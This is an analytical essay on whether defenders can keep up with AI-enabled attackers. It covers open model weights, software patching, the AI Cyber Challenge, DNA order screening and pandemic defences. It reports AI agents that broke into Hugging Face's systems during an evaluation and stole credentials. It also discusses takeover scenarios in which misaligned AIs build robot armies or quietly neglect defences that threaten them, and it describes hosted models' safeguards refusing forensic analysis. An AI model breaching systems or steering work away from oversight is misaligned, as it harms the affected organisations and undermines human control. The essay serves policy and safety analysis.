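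He proposed combining several defences against the biological attack. He guessed that cleaner air might reduce transmission fourfold, instant warnings to infected people threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Together, these would reduce transmission 18-fold, within his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold. He thought this would stop every existing airborne disease, including measles.

Whether the defences would stop a measles outbreak depends on how widely people adopt them. Each person with measles infects about 15 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold reduction in transmission would lower that to about 0.8, so the outbreak would shrink, but a tenfold reduction would leave it at 1.5 and the outbreak would keep growing. If only half of transmission happened in places with the better air, the fourfold reduction from better air would fall to 1.6-fold and the total reduction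 to about sevenfold, so each case would infect about two people.

Buterin called an all-out biological war extremely dangerous under almost any defence, and excluded mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and tiny killer drones from his argument. He did not claim that defenders would win outright, but thought that a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking. The defences would require local control of physical security, computer systems that the AI could not immediately disable, and a public that still wanted to defend itself.

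He was more optimistic than most experts about computer security. Attackers will find many flaws if only they have a superhuman tool for finding them, but software developers with the same tool can find the flaws before releasing their code, so he expects defenders to have the advantage in the long run. His evidence includes a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. This is weak support for a forecast about superhuman attackers, and the trend assumes top-quality security techniques that many organisations do not use.

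To counter persuasion, he wanted a less centralised internet and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and act in their users' interests. Universal adoption would be slow, so he suggested starting with politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions.

Buterin concluded that hostility to open source becomes riskier, because defence is least realistic when one actor gets far ahead of the rest, and spreading technology helps others keep up. But he would not call faster progress at the frontier good just because the developer publishes the result. He also wrote that "slowing down superintelligent AI is still good", preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and supported transparency rules for AI companies.

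Vitalik Buterin's argument for spreading technology is strongest when the threat is a single dominant AI. It is weaker when the threat is thousands of small attackers, because publishing a model also helps them keep up. He prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves", but such defences have to reach potential victims before attackers get the model.

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agreed with Buterin that hostility to open source was becoming riskier, that a single dominant AI was dangerous, and that longer timelines would leave more room for defence. He disagreed with relying mainly on protecting potential victims, arguing that societies deal with murder by catching murderers because they cannot make everyone impossible to kill. He wanted to decide case by case which approach was feasible.

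His main objection was that nobody would be left to build the defences. In his scenario, the leading companies merge with or crush their rivals, so almost all new technology comes from AIs with the wrong goals. A friendly AI six months behind would probably lose, and the extra work of making it trustworthy could put it further behind. A country with an unhackable power grid would still face Consensus-1's robot army. He challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing who builds the defensive tools, and when.

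Others in the discussion disagreed with Kokotajlo. Tom Davidson thought that a six-month lag might be tolerable, because an AI would need years to build the physical infrastructure for a takeover. He also suggested that staff could ask human experts to name the best defensive projects and become suspicious if their AI had left any out. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that threatened it, and that too few people would agree that the neglect was a sign of bad intent.

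Open weights would give defenders a model that the leading company could not withdraw, but would not guarantee that the model was trustworthy. Abram Demski, another participant, noted that even hundreds of AI companies would train on similar data with similar methods, so their models might have the same faults.

### Open weights in 2026

Buterin has continued to support open models. In May 2026 he welcomed a compressed version of DeepSeek V4 that runs on personal hardware with 90 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to CoinTurk's *DeepSeek V4’ün 2-bit sürümü yerel AI ile Ethereum gizliliğini güçlendirebilir*.

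In October, Vitalik Buterin backed Moonshot AI's decision to leave advanced offensive cyber capabilities out of the training data for its open model Kimi 3.1. iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad* reports that he considered it much less harmful to discriminate between uses than between users. He feared a future of identity checks and surveillance in which a person's nationality and credentials determined which models they could use. He also wrote that the world needed as much time as possible to review old code and mathematically verify new code before the most powerful cyberattacks arrived.

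This is again an argument for gaining time, although Moonshot's choice was voluntary and it still published. The time gained may be short, because users can sometimes restore missing abilities with further training. Buterin's distinction also counts against defender-first access, which gives defenders a capable model before the public, since that means choosing between users. Yet leaving a capability out for everyone also denies it to defenders who want to test their own systems.

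He still expects defenders to come out ahead. iProUP reports that he is betting about 90% of his wealth that AI will not destroy the security of cryptocurrency, and that he has committed $40 million to biological defence, cybersecurity and secure hardware.

By December his concern had shifted towards closed laboratories. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* describes his criticism of "Plan C", under which safety-minded companies would take the lead in AI, push for a worldwide halt, and share the benefits later. He argued that several companies might each try this and end up racing one another. He was sympathetic to open-weight developers, because countries could otherwise come to depend on a few firms, and he called for defensive AI tools to be spread widely.

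He separately suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single organisation could easily control the full set. Such a model could not be open-weight, because anyone who downloaded the full weights could run it without the jurisdictions' consent.

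## Cyber defence

Buterin's optimism about computer security applies best to new software, because developers can search it for flaws before releasing it. But attackers also break into machines whose software nobody has updated for years, and tools that find flaws do not install updates on those machines.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Suppose a free program for reading image files has a flaw that lets a malicious image take over the machine that opens it. Someone has to find the flaw, and the volunteers who maintain the program then have to write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Every company that built the program into a product has to include the fix in its own update and send it out. If the product is a hospital scanner, the manufacturer may have to test the update on the scanner first. The hospital remains exposed until it installs the update.

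An attacker has less to do than a defender. The attacker only needs to find a flaw, or hear about one, and write code that exploits it before a hospital installs the fix.

AI has changed how defenders find flaws and draft fixes much more than how they distribute and install those fixes. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at the security company Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can do in hours a security assessment that used to take several people six months. Theori sells this kind of work, but independent evidence also shows that models can find flaws and draft fixes quickly. Where one company controls the updates, as with phones and browsers, it can distribute a fix quickly, and could before language models. Installing a fix on a hospital scanner still requires a manufacturer that supports the scanner and a time when no patient needs it.

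Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the company fixed it in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. If AI doubles the number of fixes and nobody installs them any faster, machines that are updated late will be exposed to more published flaws.

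### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding flaws. In their model, the defender's software contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random and independently of the other. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to end up with

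min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

usable flaws. The first term is the number the attacker finds, and the rest is the chance that the defender missed any given one. The minimums are there only because neither side can find more flaws than exist.

Suppose there are ten flaws, and the attacker and defender each find one. They have probably found different flaws, so the attacker is left with an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender has not found. If each side finds five, that average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, the defender has missed only one, and the average falls back to 0.9. More searching by both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defending army leaves gaps until it is large enough to guard the whole border.

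They treat a better flaw-finding tool as extra effort by everyone who has it. Their model predicts that automation will help attackers until defenders can find most of the flaws in their own systems, and defenders after that. They call the effect ambiguous even in the short run, because two automated tools may find the same flaws more often than two people would. If both sides found the same flaws, the defender could patch them all and leave the attacker with none. Open weights might increase this overlap by letting both sides run the same model, although an attacker can modify the model or run it for longer.

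The long-run prediction also requires defenders to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. A bigger limitation is that the model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender knows about it. If defenders install fixes in time for only a share *q* of the flaws they find, and each side finds *x* flaws, the attacker can still use *x*(1 − *qx*/*N*) of the flaws it found. The table shows the result for ten flaws and three values of *q*.

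| Flaws each side finds | All known flaws fixed in time | 65% fixed in time | 20% fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.5 | 8.0 |

The attacker's total peaks when each side finds *N*/(2*q*) flaws. If *q* is one half or less, that peak lies at or beyond the total number of flaws, so the attacker's total keeps rising as both sides find more. Better flaw-finding tools on both sides then make things steadily worse for an organisation that installs fewer than half of its fixes in time. The original model's optimistic long-run result therefore depends as much on installing fixes in time as on AI.

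### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest public test of automatically finding and fixing software flaws was a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws.

The seven finalist systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them. The systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

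DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the agency's figure of about $152 per task is an average over every successful submission, including judgements on whether somebody else's bug report was correct. The average cost per fixed flaw was much higher, at about $6,600. This is the total spending on computing and language models, about $359,000, divided by the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that the teams fixed. One system working alone might cost less per flaw, because several teams often spent money on the same one. The presentation also shows that all 11 real flaws the teams fixed were in Java programs. They fixed none of the six real flaws they found in C, the main language of the Linux kernel.

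Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tried simpler tools on the same problems. A standard fuzzer, which feeds a program many varied inputs to make it fail, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly because their language models could work out what kind of input would reach the faulty code. Reliability mattered at least as much as sophistication. Two of the three leading systems stopped working partway through, and the researchers estimate that a system running the basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

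Their results on patches are less encouraging. For each of the 63 flaws, they gave a general-purpose coding agent, running on a model from February 2025, an input that triggered the flaw. The agent wrote patches that passed every automated check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 of those patches. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others blocked one way of triggering the flaw but not another. A few introduced new bugs. Running this agent and a second one cost $341, while checking both agents' patches took two person-weeks.

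The two top-ranked finalists' patches were correct about 80% of the time, while two other finalists' patches were correct less than a third of the time. Newer models probably do better. But tests don't catch every wrong patch, so maintainers, who were already short of time, still have to read the code. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that backlogs of bug reports forced two reporting programmes to close, one for the widely used data-transfer tool cURL and one run by the company HackerOne.

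The finalists then searched real software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, finding 54 of 63 planted flaws would put defenders well past the point where more searching starts to help them. But nobody knows how many flaws real software contains, and the steady discovery of new ones in Linux suggests that defenders are still far from finding them all.

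### How long installation takes

The best figures on patch installation come from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which looked at more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. CyberScoop reports the study's main results on patching. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) adds detail from over a billion repair records that Abbasi's employer, the security company Qualys, supplied for the study. Both focus on flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists because attackers are already using them. The table combines their figures with estimates from Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, of how soon attackers exploit a flaw.

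| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Median time for an organisation to patch a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of known-exploited flaws that organisations fixed completely | 38% | 26% |
| Share of known-exploited flaws still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Average time from the release of a fix to the first attack | −1 day | −7 days |

The 65% in the earlier table comes from the third row and is the approximate share of flaws that organisations had closed after four weeks. The negative numbers in the last row mean that attacks began, on average, before a fix existed. The same measure was 63 days in 2018, so defenders have lost about ten weeks in seven years. Installing fixes faster cannot prevent attacks that begin before the fix exists, but it shortens the time other attackers have to copy them.

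The average in the last row covers only flaws that attackers exploited, which Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* puts at 0.8% of all flaws disclosed in 2025, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. An organisation that correctly guessed which flaws attackers would use could ignore more than 99% of its backlog. That strategy gets riskier if AI makes exploits so easy to write that attackers start using many more of the disclosed flaws.

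Defenders are closing flaws as quickly as before, but they have many more to close. Abbasi reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of known-exploited flaws across the machines in the data grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. About 9% of these seem likely to stay open indefinitely. The nine-day median is shorter than Verizon's 43 days, probably because Abbasi counts each machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fully patched only when an organisation has fixed it on every affected machine.

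Verizon suggested that these figures may be close to a "speed of light" for any process that relies on people to sort, approve and schedule repairs. Abbasi concludes that extra staff and tools cannot close the gap, and that organisations need software that installs fixes by itself. Qualys has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but four years of data are at least consistent with it. If he is right, a government would achieve little by giving hospitals and councils more money for their existing repair process. Automatic installation is also risky, because it removes the people who might have noticed a faulty patch. That risk may be acceptable for a website, but a bad patch on a ventilator could kill someone.

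Patching also protects against only some attacks. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, making flaws a more common way in than stolen passwords for the first time in the study's 19 years. Even perfect patching would not have stopped the other 69% at the point of entry. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, found a similar share in Mandiant's investigations, and reports that phone calls in which attackers trick staff have become the second most common route. Organisations need other defences against such attacks, such as strict limits on what each account can do. Offline backups need more care than they used to, because ransomware gangs now find and delete backups before demanding money.

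These figures cover 2025 and predate the most capable current models. Kutscher did not think AI directly caused that year's breaches, and blamed most of them on ordinary human and organisational failures. The figures therefore measure defenders' speed but not that of attackers using the newest models.

### Why defenders want open models

Advocates of open weights argue that defenders need models that they can run on their own machines and that will not refuse to examine an attack. The best-documented case is Hugging Face's investigation of a breach in July 2026. While OpenAI was running a model evaluation, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and stole credentials (OpenAI, 2026).

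The agents had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first sent the log to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on Hugging Face's own servers. It helped them reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours instead of the days it would usually have taken.

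In Hugging Face's own account of the incident, GLM-5.2 did only the forensic work. A separate monitoring system, which also used a language model, raised the alarm, and staff closed the hole and replaced the stolen credentials. Some other accounts credit GLM-5.2 with more. Fortune (2026) wrote that the company used it to detect the attack, and an article for CEPA, a think tank, said that it defused the danger.

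Providers could avoid such refusals by approving known defenders in advance, but they would find it harder to keep defenders' data private. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own systems, so the attack data, including the passwords and keys in it, did not leave them. Hugging Face advises organisations to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

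In the CEPA article, Brian Williamson, a consultant whose firm's clients have included technology companies, argues more broadly. He says sophisticated attackers will get capable models whatever the law says, so a restriction will at best delay them and may leave defenders worse off. His premise leaves out less skilled attackers, whom a restriction hinders most. He also dismisses delay too quickly. If an organisation needs 43 days to install a fix, a two-month delay can give it time to do so before an attack.

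The AI Cyber Challenge shows that AI can help defenders a great deal, but not that they need open weights to get that help, at least for checking public code that contains no secrets. The teams published the code of their systems, but much of the reasoning came from hosted models, for which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave every team $50,000 in credits.

De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that attackers receive the same model on the same day as defenders, and that the developer can no longer control what they do with it. This is the main reply to the case for openness. His evidence on capability is thin by current standards, because it rests largely on DeepSeek's R1 scoring over 90% on a multiple-choice test of offensive cyber knowledge, and answering questions is much easier than breaking into a network. The claim that Zhipu's latest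 open model can build complete exploits would be much stronger evidence, if true.

De Gregorio wants governments to control specific dangerous capabilities that a model has shown in testing, such as reliably writing exploits for critical flaws, rather than restrict whole models. He also wants more support for defensive AI. Removing a dangerous capability from a model would also deny it to defenders, as with Moonshot's Kimi 3.1.

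### Fast and slow targets

When attackers and defenders have the same model, the outcome depends largely on how quickly fixes reach the target.

The substitution claim is strongest for services that a single well-funded company runs and updates itself, such as a large email provider or a cloud platform. The company owns the code, so it can search for flaws with the best models available, open or closed. It can write a fix and install it on all its servers the same day, without waiting for customers to act. In the extended model, *q* is close to one for these services, and better tools on both sides eventually leave attackers with almost nothing. Phones and browsers that update themselves come close to this, as long as the manufacturer still supports them. A release restriction would add little protection here, and could do harm if it kept a useful model from the company's engineers.

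The case is much weaker for hospitals. An ARPA-H official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* said that healthcare organisations take an average of 491 days to patch a flaw, against 60 to 90 days in other sectors. This average is not comparable with Verizon's median, but the gap between sectors is large. Even a six-month delay in releasing a dangerous model would cover little more than a third of the 491 days.

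Operators of other critical infrastructure have similar problems. Much of their equipment is old and heavily customised, which makes patches hard to test, and some of it cannot be patched at all. Free tools have not solved this. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations to search for flaws. Others did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, thought their own staff were good enough, or could not get permission. More money would help with only some of these obstacles. The best result so far came from a partnership between the security company Trail of Bits and the US health department, which has fixed many flaws in medical devices by working directly with hospitals and their suppliers.

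When patching fails, defenders fall back on detection, which is also poor on some of this equipment. Kutscher reports that spies increasingly break into routers and similar network devices, which usually cannot run security software. Some intruders stayed for nearly 400 days, but many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how the attackers got in had gone by the time anyone noticed.

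Small firms often have nobody assigned to install fixes, let alone to investigate 17,000 events using a private model. They do best when they rent their software from a large provider, because the provider installs the fixes. If they run their own server, they may never learn that a fix exists.

Abandoned software is the hardest case, because nobody is left to write fixes or distribute them. If the source code is public, a volunteer might use an open model to write a fix, but the machines running the software still check for updates from the original developers, who no longer publish any. If the source code was never public, the volunteer has to work from the machine code, which current models analyse much less well. The realistic defences are to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet, and both are expensive.

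Slow patching does not automatically justify a release restriction. A hospital with a flaw that has been public for a year is already open to anyone with existing tools, so a new model may add little to its risk. The model would add risk mainly by letting criminals attack many more hospitals. Breaking into an old, unusual system takes skilled work, and there are too few skilled criminals to attack every vulnerable hospital. A model that does this work cheaply would ease that shortage, and criminals would have it years before the hospitals had replaced their equipment.

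## Biological defence

The substitution claim is hardest to defend where the possible loss is largest. A break-in at a hospital can lead to deaths, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. In the two-factor model, the larger the potential loss, the more of it defences must prevent before a restriction becomes unnecessary.

Screening DNA orders makes dangerous material harder to get. If an attacker succeeds anyway, early detection, protective equipment, clean air and medicines can limit how far the disease spreads and how many people it kills.

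### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely buy made-to-order DNA by sending a supplier the sequence they want. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and investigates the customer before making anything that matches.

*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American screening back to 2002, when the synthesis of poliovirus showed that people could misuse nucleic acid synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, but suppliers were free to ignore it. The US government backed screening with verification and penalties only on 5 November 2026, about two decades later.

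*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the new policy's requirements. Anyone who takes federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and report flagged orders. The standards agency NIST will test the screening software by trying to get dangerous sequences past it. A laboratory that violates the policy can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

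It does not cover laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal money. Suppliers that serve only such customers have little reason to pay for screening. Gammack, who heads a company that makes synthetic DNA, warns in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip the checks may win orders from those who do the screening.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticism from researchers who spoke to *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the 50-nucleotide minimum leaves a loophole. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the rules on benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, apply only to new machines, and that people can alter an organism without synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the shift to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get the money to do its part in time.

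American rules also don't apply abroad. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so a customer refused in one country might try another. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

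Congress could close the domestic gap. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders, whoever pays for them. In a June open letter, announced in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a legal requirement. People who disagree about open weights can agree on mandatory screening, probably in part because DNA suppliers would bear most of the cost.

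Screening is weakest against unknown pathogens, because most systems look for a resemblance to a known one. AI design tools worsen this weakness. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* describes a study led by Microsoft in which such tools produced variants of dangerous proteins that differed enough from the originals to evade suppliers' software. Suppliers can update the software, but they will have to keep doing so.

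Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has long championed screening. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write on its behalf that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because laboratory methods have advanced. They also think that many current protocols may need patches to cope with AI agents. By 2030, they want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies only to suppliers that screen, about 28% of all suppliers could still let a dangerous order through (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). They therefore also aim to stop attackers from telling which suppliers these are. As far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop machines.

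In NTIA's weapon scenario, officials could control materials instead of restricting model weights. DNA screening is the nearest real example of this approach, but in late 2026 its coverage is too patchy to rely on alone.

### Early detection

Doctors may spot a new disease from a cluster of unusual illnesses, but only after people are sick enough to seek help. Sewage testing can be faster, because infected people often shed the pathogen's genetic material before they feel ill, and one sample covers a whole neighbourhood. During the Covid pandemic, many cities set up such testing within months, since the sewers and laboratories already existed.

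Most of these programmes test for a list of known pathogens and would miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so an analyst can notice an unfamiliar sequence becoming more common. It is more expensive and much less widespread than testing for listed pathogens, and a pathogen is hard to detect this way while it is still rare in the sewage. Expanding it would take trained analysts as well as machines.

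If each infected person infects three others and each round of infection takes five days, the number of new cases per round multiplies by 27 in 15 days. A system that raises the alarm 15 days earlier therefore leaves health officials with one twenty-seventh as many cases to deal with, though they still need an effective way to respond.

### How much slowing is enough

An outbreak shrinks only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. If each case would otherwise infect three, measures must cut transmission by more than two thirds. A 60% cut leaves 1.2 infections per case (3 × 0.4), so the outbreak keeps growing, while a 70% cut leaves 0.9, so it dies out.

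The table shows the course of an outbreak that starts with 100 cases. The third column does not account for immunity. The fourth comes from a standard formula, *z* = 1 − e<sup>−*Rz*</sup>, where *z* is the share of people eventually infected and *R* is the number of people each case infects. The formula assumes a large population in which everyone mixes evenly, nobody is immune at the start, and the measures stay in force throughout.

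| Cut in transmission | Each case infects | New cases in the tenth round | Share of people eventually infected | Infections prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 5.9 million | 94% | None |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5,800 | 58% | 38% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 620 | 31% | 67% |
| 70% | 0.9 | 35 | Close to zero | Nearly all |

The last column corresponds roughly to *d* in the two-factor model, the share of the loss that defences prevent. A 60% cut gives about 67%, which is just about enough to make the invented restriction unnecessary when the potential loss is 100, but far short of the 97% needed when it is 1,000. A 70% cut is enough in both cases. Biological defences can therefore look inadequate until they cross a threshold, and then work very well. This favours spending enough to cross it, but also means that a small overestimate of how well the measures work can be disastrous.

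### Protective equipment

A respirator is a tight-fitting mask whose filter catches particles whatever they contain, so it should work against an unknown airborne pathogen. The American N95 standard requires the filter to stop at least 95% of test particles, although air leaking around the edges reduces the protection. Respirators do little against pathogens that spread through food or touch.

Respirators already in storage can be handed out in minutes, but without a stockpile, people have to wait for factories to make them. That wait can be long when every country orders in the same month, as hospitals found in early 2020. Stockpiles are meant mainly for health workers, and disposable respirators expire. Reusable ones with replaceable filters suit a larger reserve because one can last a worker through months of an outbreak.

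A severe pandemic would also threaten the people who run power stations, water supplies and food deliveries. Supplying these workers with respirators would require a much larger stock than hospitals need, along with training in how to fit them. People must also know about the outbreak and agree to wear respirators, so respirators, unlike a building's air supply, depend on detection.

### Cleaner indoor air

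Building managers can remove airborne pathogens by bringing in outdoor air or filtering indoor air, and can inactivate them with ultraviolet lamps. These methods work before anyone has identified the pathogen or detected an outbreak.

In a room where air mixes evenly, supplying five times as much clean air cuts the steady level of particles by about 80%. Total transmission would fall by less than that, because people also infect each other at close range and in places where the air supply hasn't been upgraded. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has recommended at least five air changes an hour since 2023, but the recommendation isn't binding, and many rooms get much less.

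Suppose that half of all transmission happens through shared air in rooms that get the upgrade, and that infections there fall by 80%. Each case then infects 3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 1.8 people instead of three. If respirators halve the remaining transmission everywhere, each case infects 0.9 people and the outbreak shrinks. With respirators alone, each case would infect 1.5 people and the outbreak would still grow. Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* multiplied reductions in the same way, with more optimistic guesses.

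A school can plug in a portable air filter the day it arrives. Refitting ventilation takes far longer, because owners usually wait until they renovate. If owners upgraded 5% of buildings a year, a modest rate chosen for illustration, half would have cleaner air after ten years. Homes would probably come last, although people spend most of their time in them.

The evidence is weakest on whether removing particles from the air prevents illness. Engineers can measure how quickly a device clears particles from a test room, but it is much harder to show how many infections it prevents among office workers, who can also be infected on trains, in restaurants and at home. Large trials in ordinary buildings would be a fairly cheap way to find out whether a 70% cut is realistic.

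### Vaccines and treatments

A vaccine can end a pandemic that other measures only slow, but scientists cannot design one until they know the pathogen. They can then work quickly. Chinese scientists published the Covid virus's genome in January 2020, the first human trial of a vaccine began in March, and regulators authorised the first widely tested vaccines in December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time.

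Delivering the vaccines took longer still. At the end of 2021, about half of the world's people had completed an initial course of COVID-19 vaccination, while fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received even a first dose.

A vaccine against a new pathogen might be harder to design than the COVID-19 vaccines were. Vaccine designers in 2020 could build on years of work on related coronaviruses, whereas four decades of research have produced no vaccine against HIV. CEPI, a coalition that funds vaccine development, wants to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a threat. In August 2025, however, the US health department began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that was quickest to design in 2020.

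Treatments have similar limits. Most antiviral drugs work against only a few viruses, whereas many antibiotics work against a range of bacteria. A doctor can start these antibiotics before a laboratory has identified the bacterium.

Slowing the spread makes a faster vaccine much more valuable. If each case infects 1.2 others five days later, an outbreak grows 38-fold in 100 days but about 170,000-fold in 330 days, unless immunity slows it first. A 60% cut in transmission might therefore be enough if a vaccine arrives in 100 days, but fail badly if it takes as long as the Covid vaccines did. Gronvall, who supports DNA screening as one measure among many, wants more money for vaccine development and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural outbreaks.

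### Whether biology favours attackers

Dario Amodei's main objection to relying on defenders concerns biology. In the reply Anthropic published in July 2026, he worried that a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He argued that defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid to develop and manufacture Covid vaccines.

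The first Covid vaccine doses were authorised within 12 months of the genome's publication, but protecting most of the world took years. Covid also makes defence look easier than it would be against a pathogen designed to get around a vaccine. However, a vaccine programme of this kind starts after the pathogen appears and is the slowest defence available, so its record provides little evidence about defences that can be in place beforehand.

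An air filter installed in 2026 would already be running if an attack came in 2028, so the attacker would gain no advantage over it by moving quickly. Stockpiled respirators are almost as good. Amodei's asymmetry between attack and defence is therefore partly a result of when societies spend money on defence, and a country that prepared early could reduce it.

Preparing early does not remove all of the attacker's advantage, because an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to cover most of the places where people infect each other, in every country that wants protection. Air cleaning and masks also do little against diseases that barely spread through the air. More contagious pathogens are harder to contain. To stop an outbreak from growing, measures must cut transmission by more than 67% if each case infects three others, and by more than 83% if each case infects six.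 No country has shown that it can keep transmission that low for months using only air cleaning and masks.

Amodei's argument also depends on the model being capable enough to make an attacker's work quick, and on the materials being easy to get. Better DNA screening would make the materials harder to get. There is now some evidence on the first condition, from research into what models can do for a person in a laboratory.

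As of 2026, his claim is more persuasive than the reply to it. The passive defences that might give defenders the advantage exist as products and recommendations, but too few buildings have them. That is a reason to buy them, though it does not support a policy that assumes they are already installed.

### What AI adds

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either the internet alone or the internet plus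 the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed it (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful.

Other results slightly favour the models. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, and they did so about six days sooner. Those with models also got further through 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimate that models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent both with models giving no help and with models more than doubling the success rate.

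In the chat records, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong, and beginners could not spot the errors. This may be why the models did not help more. Beginners who used the models more did no better in the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a hand movement is easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

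The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

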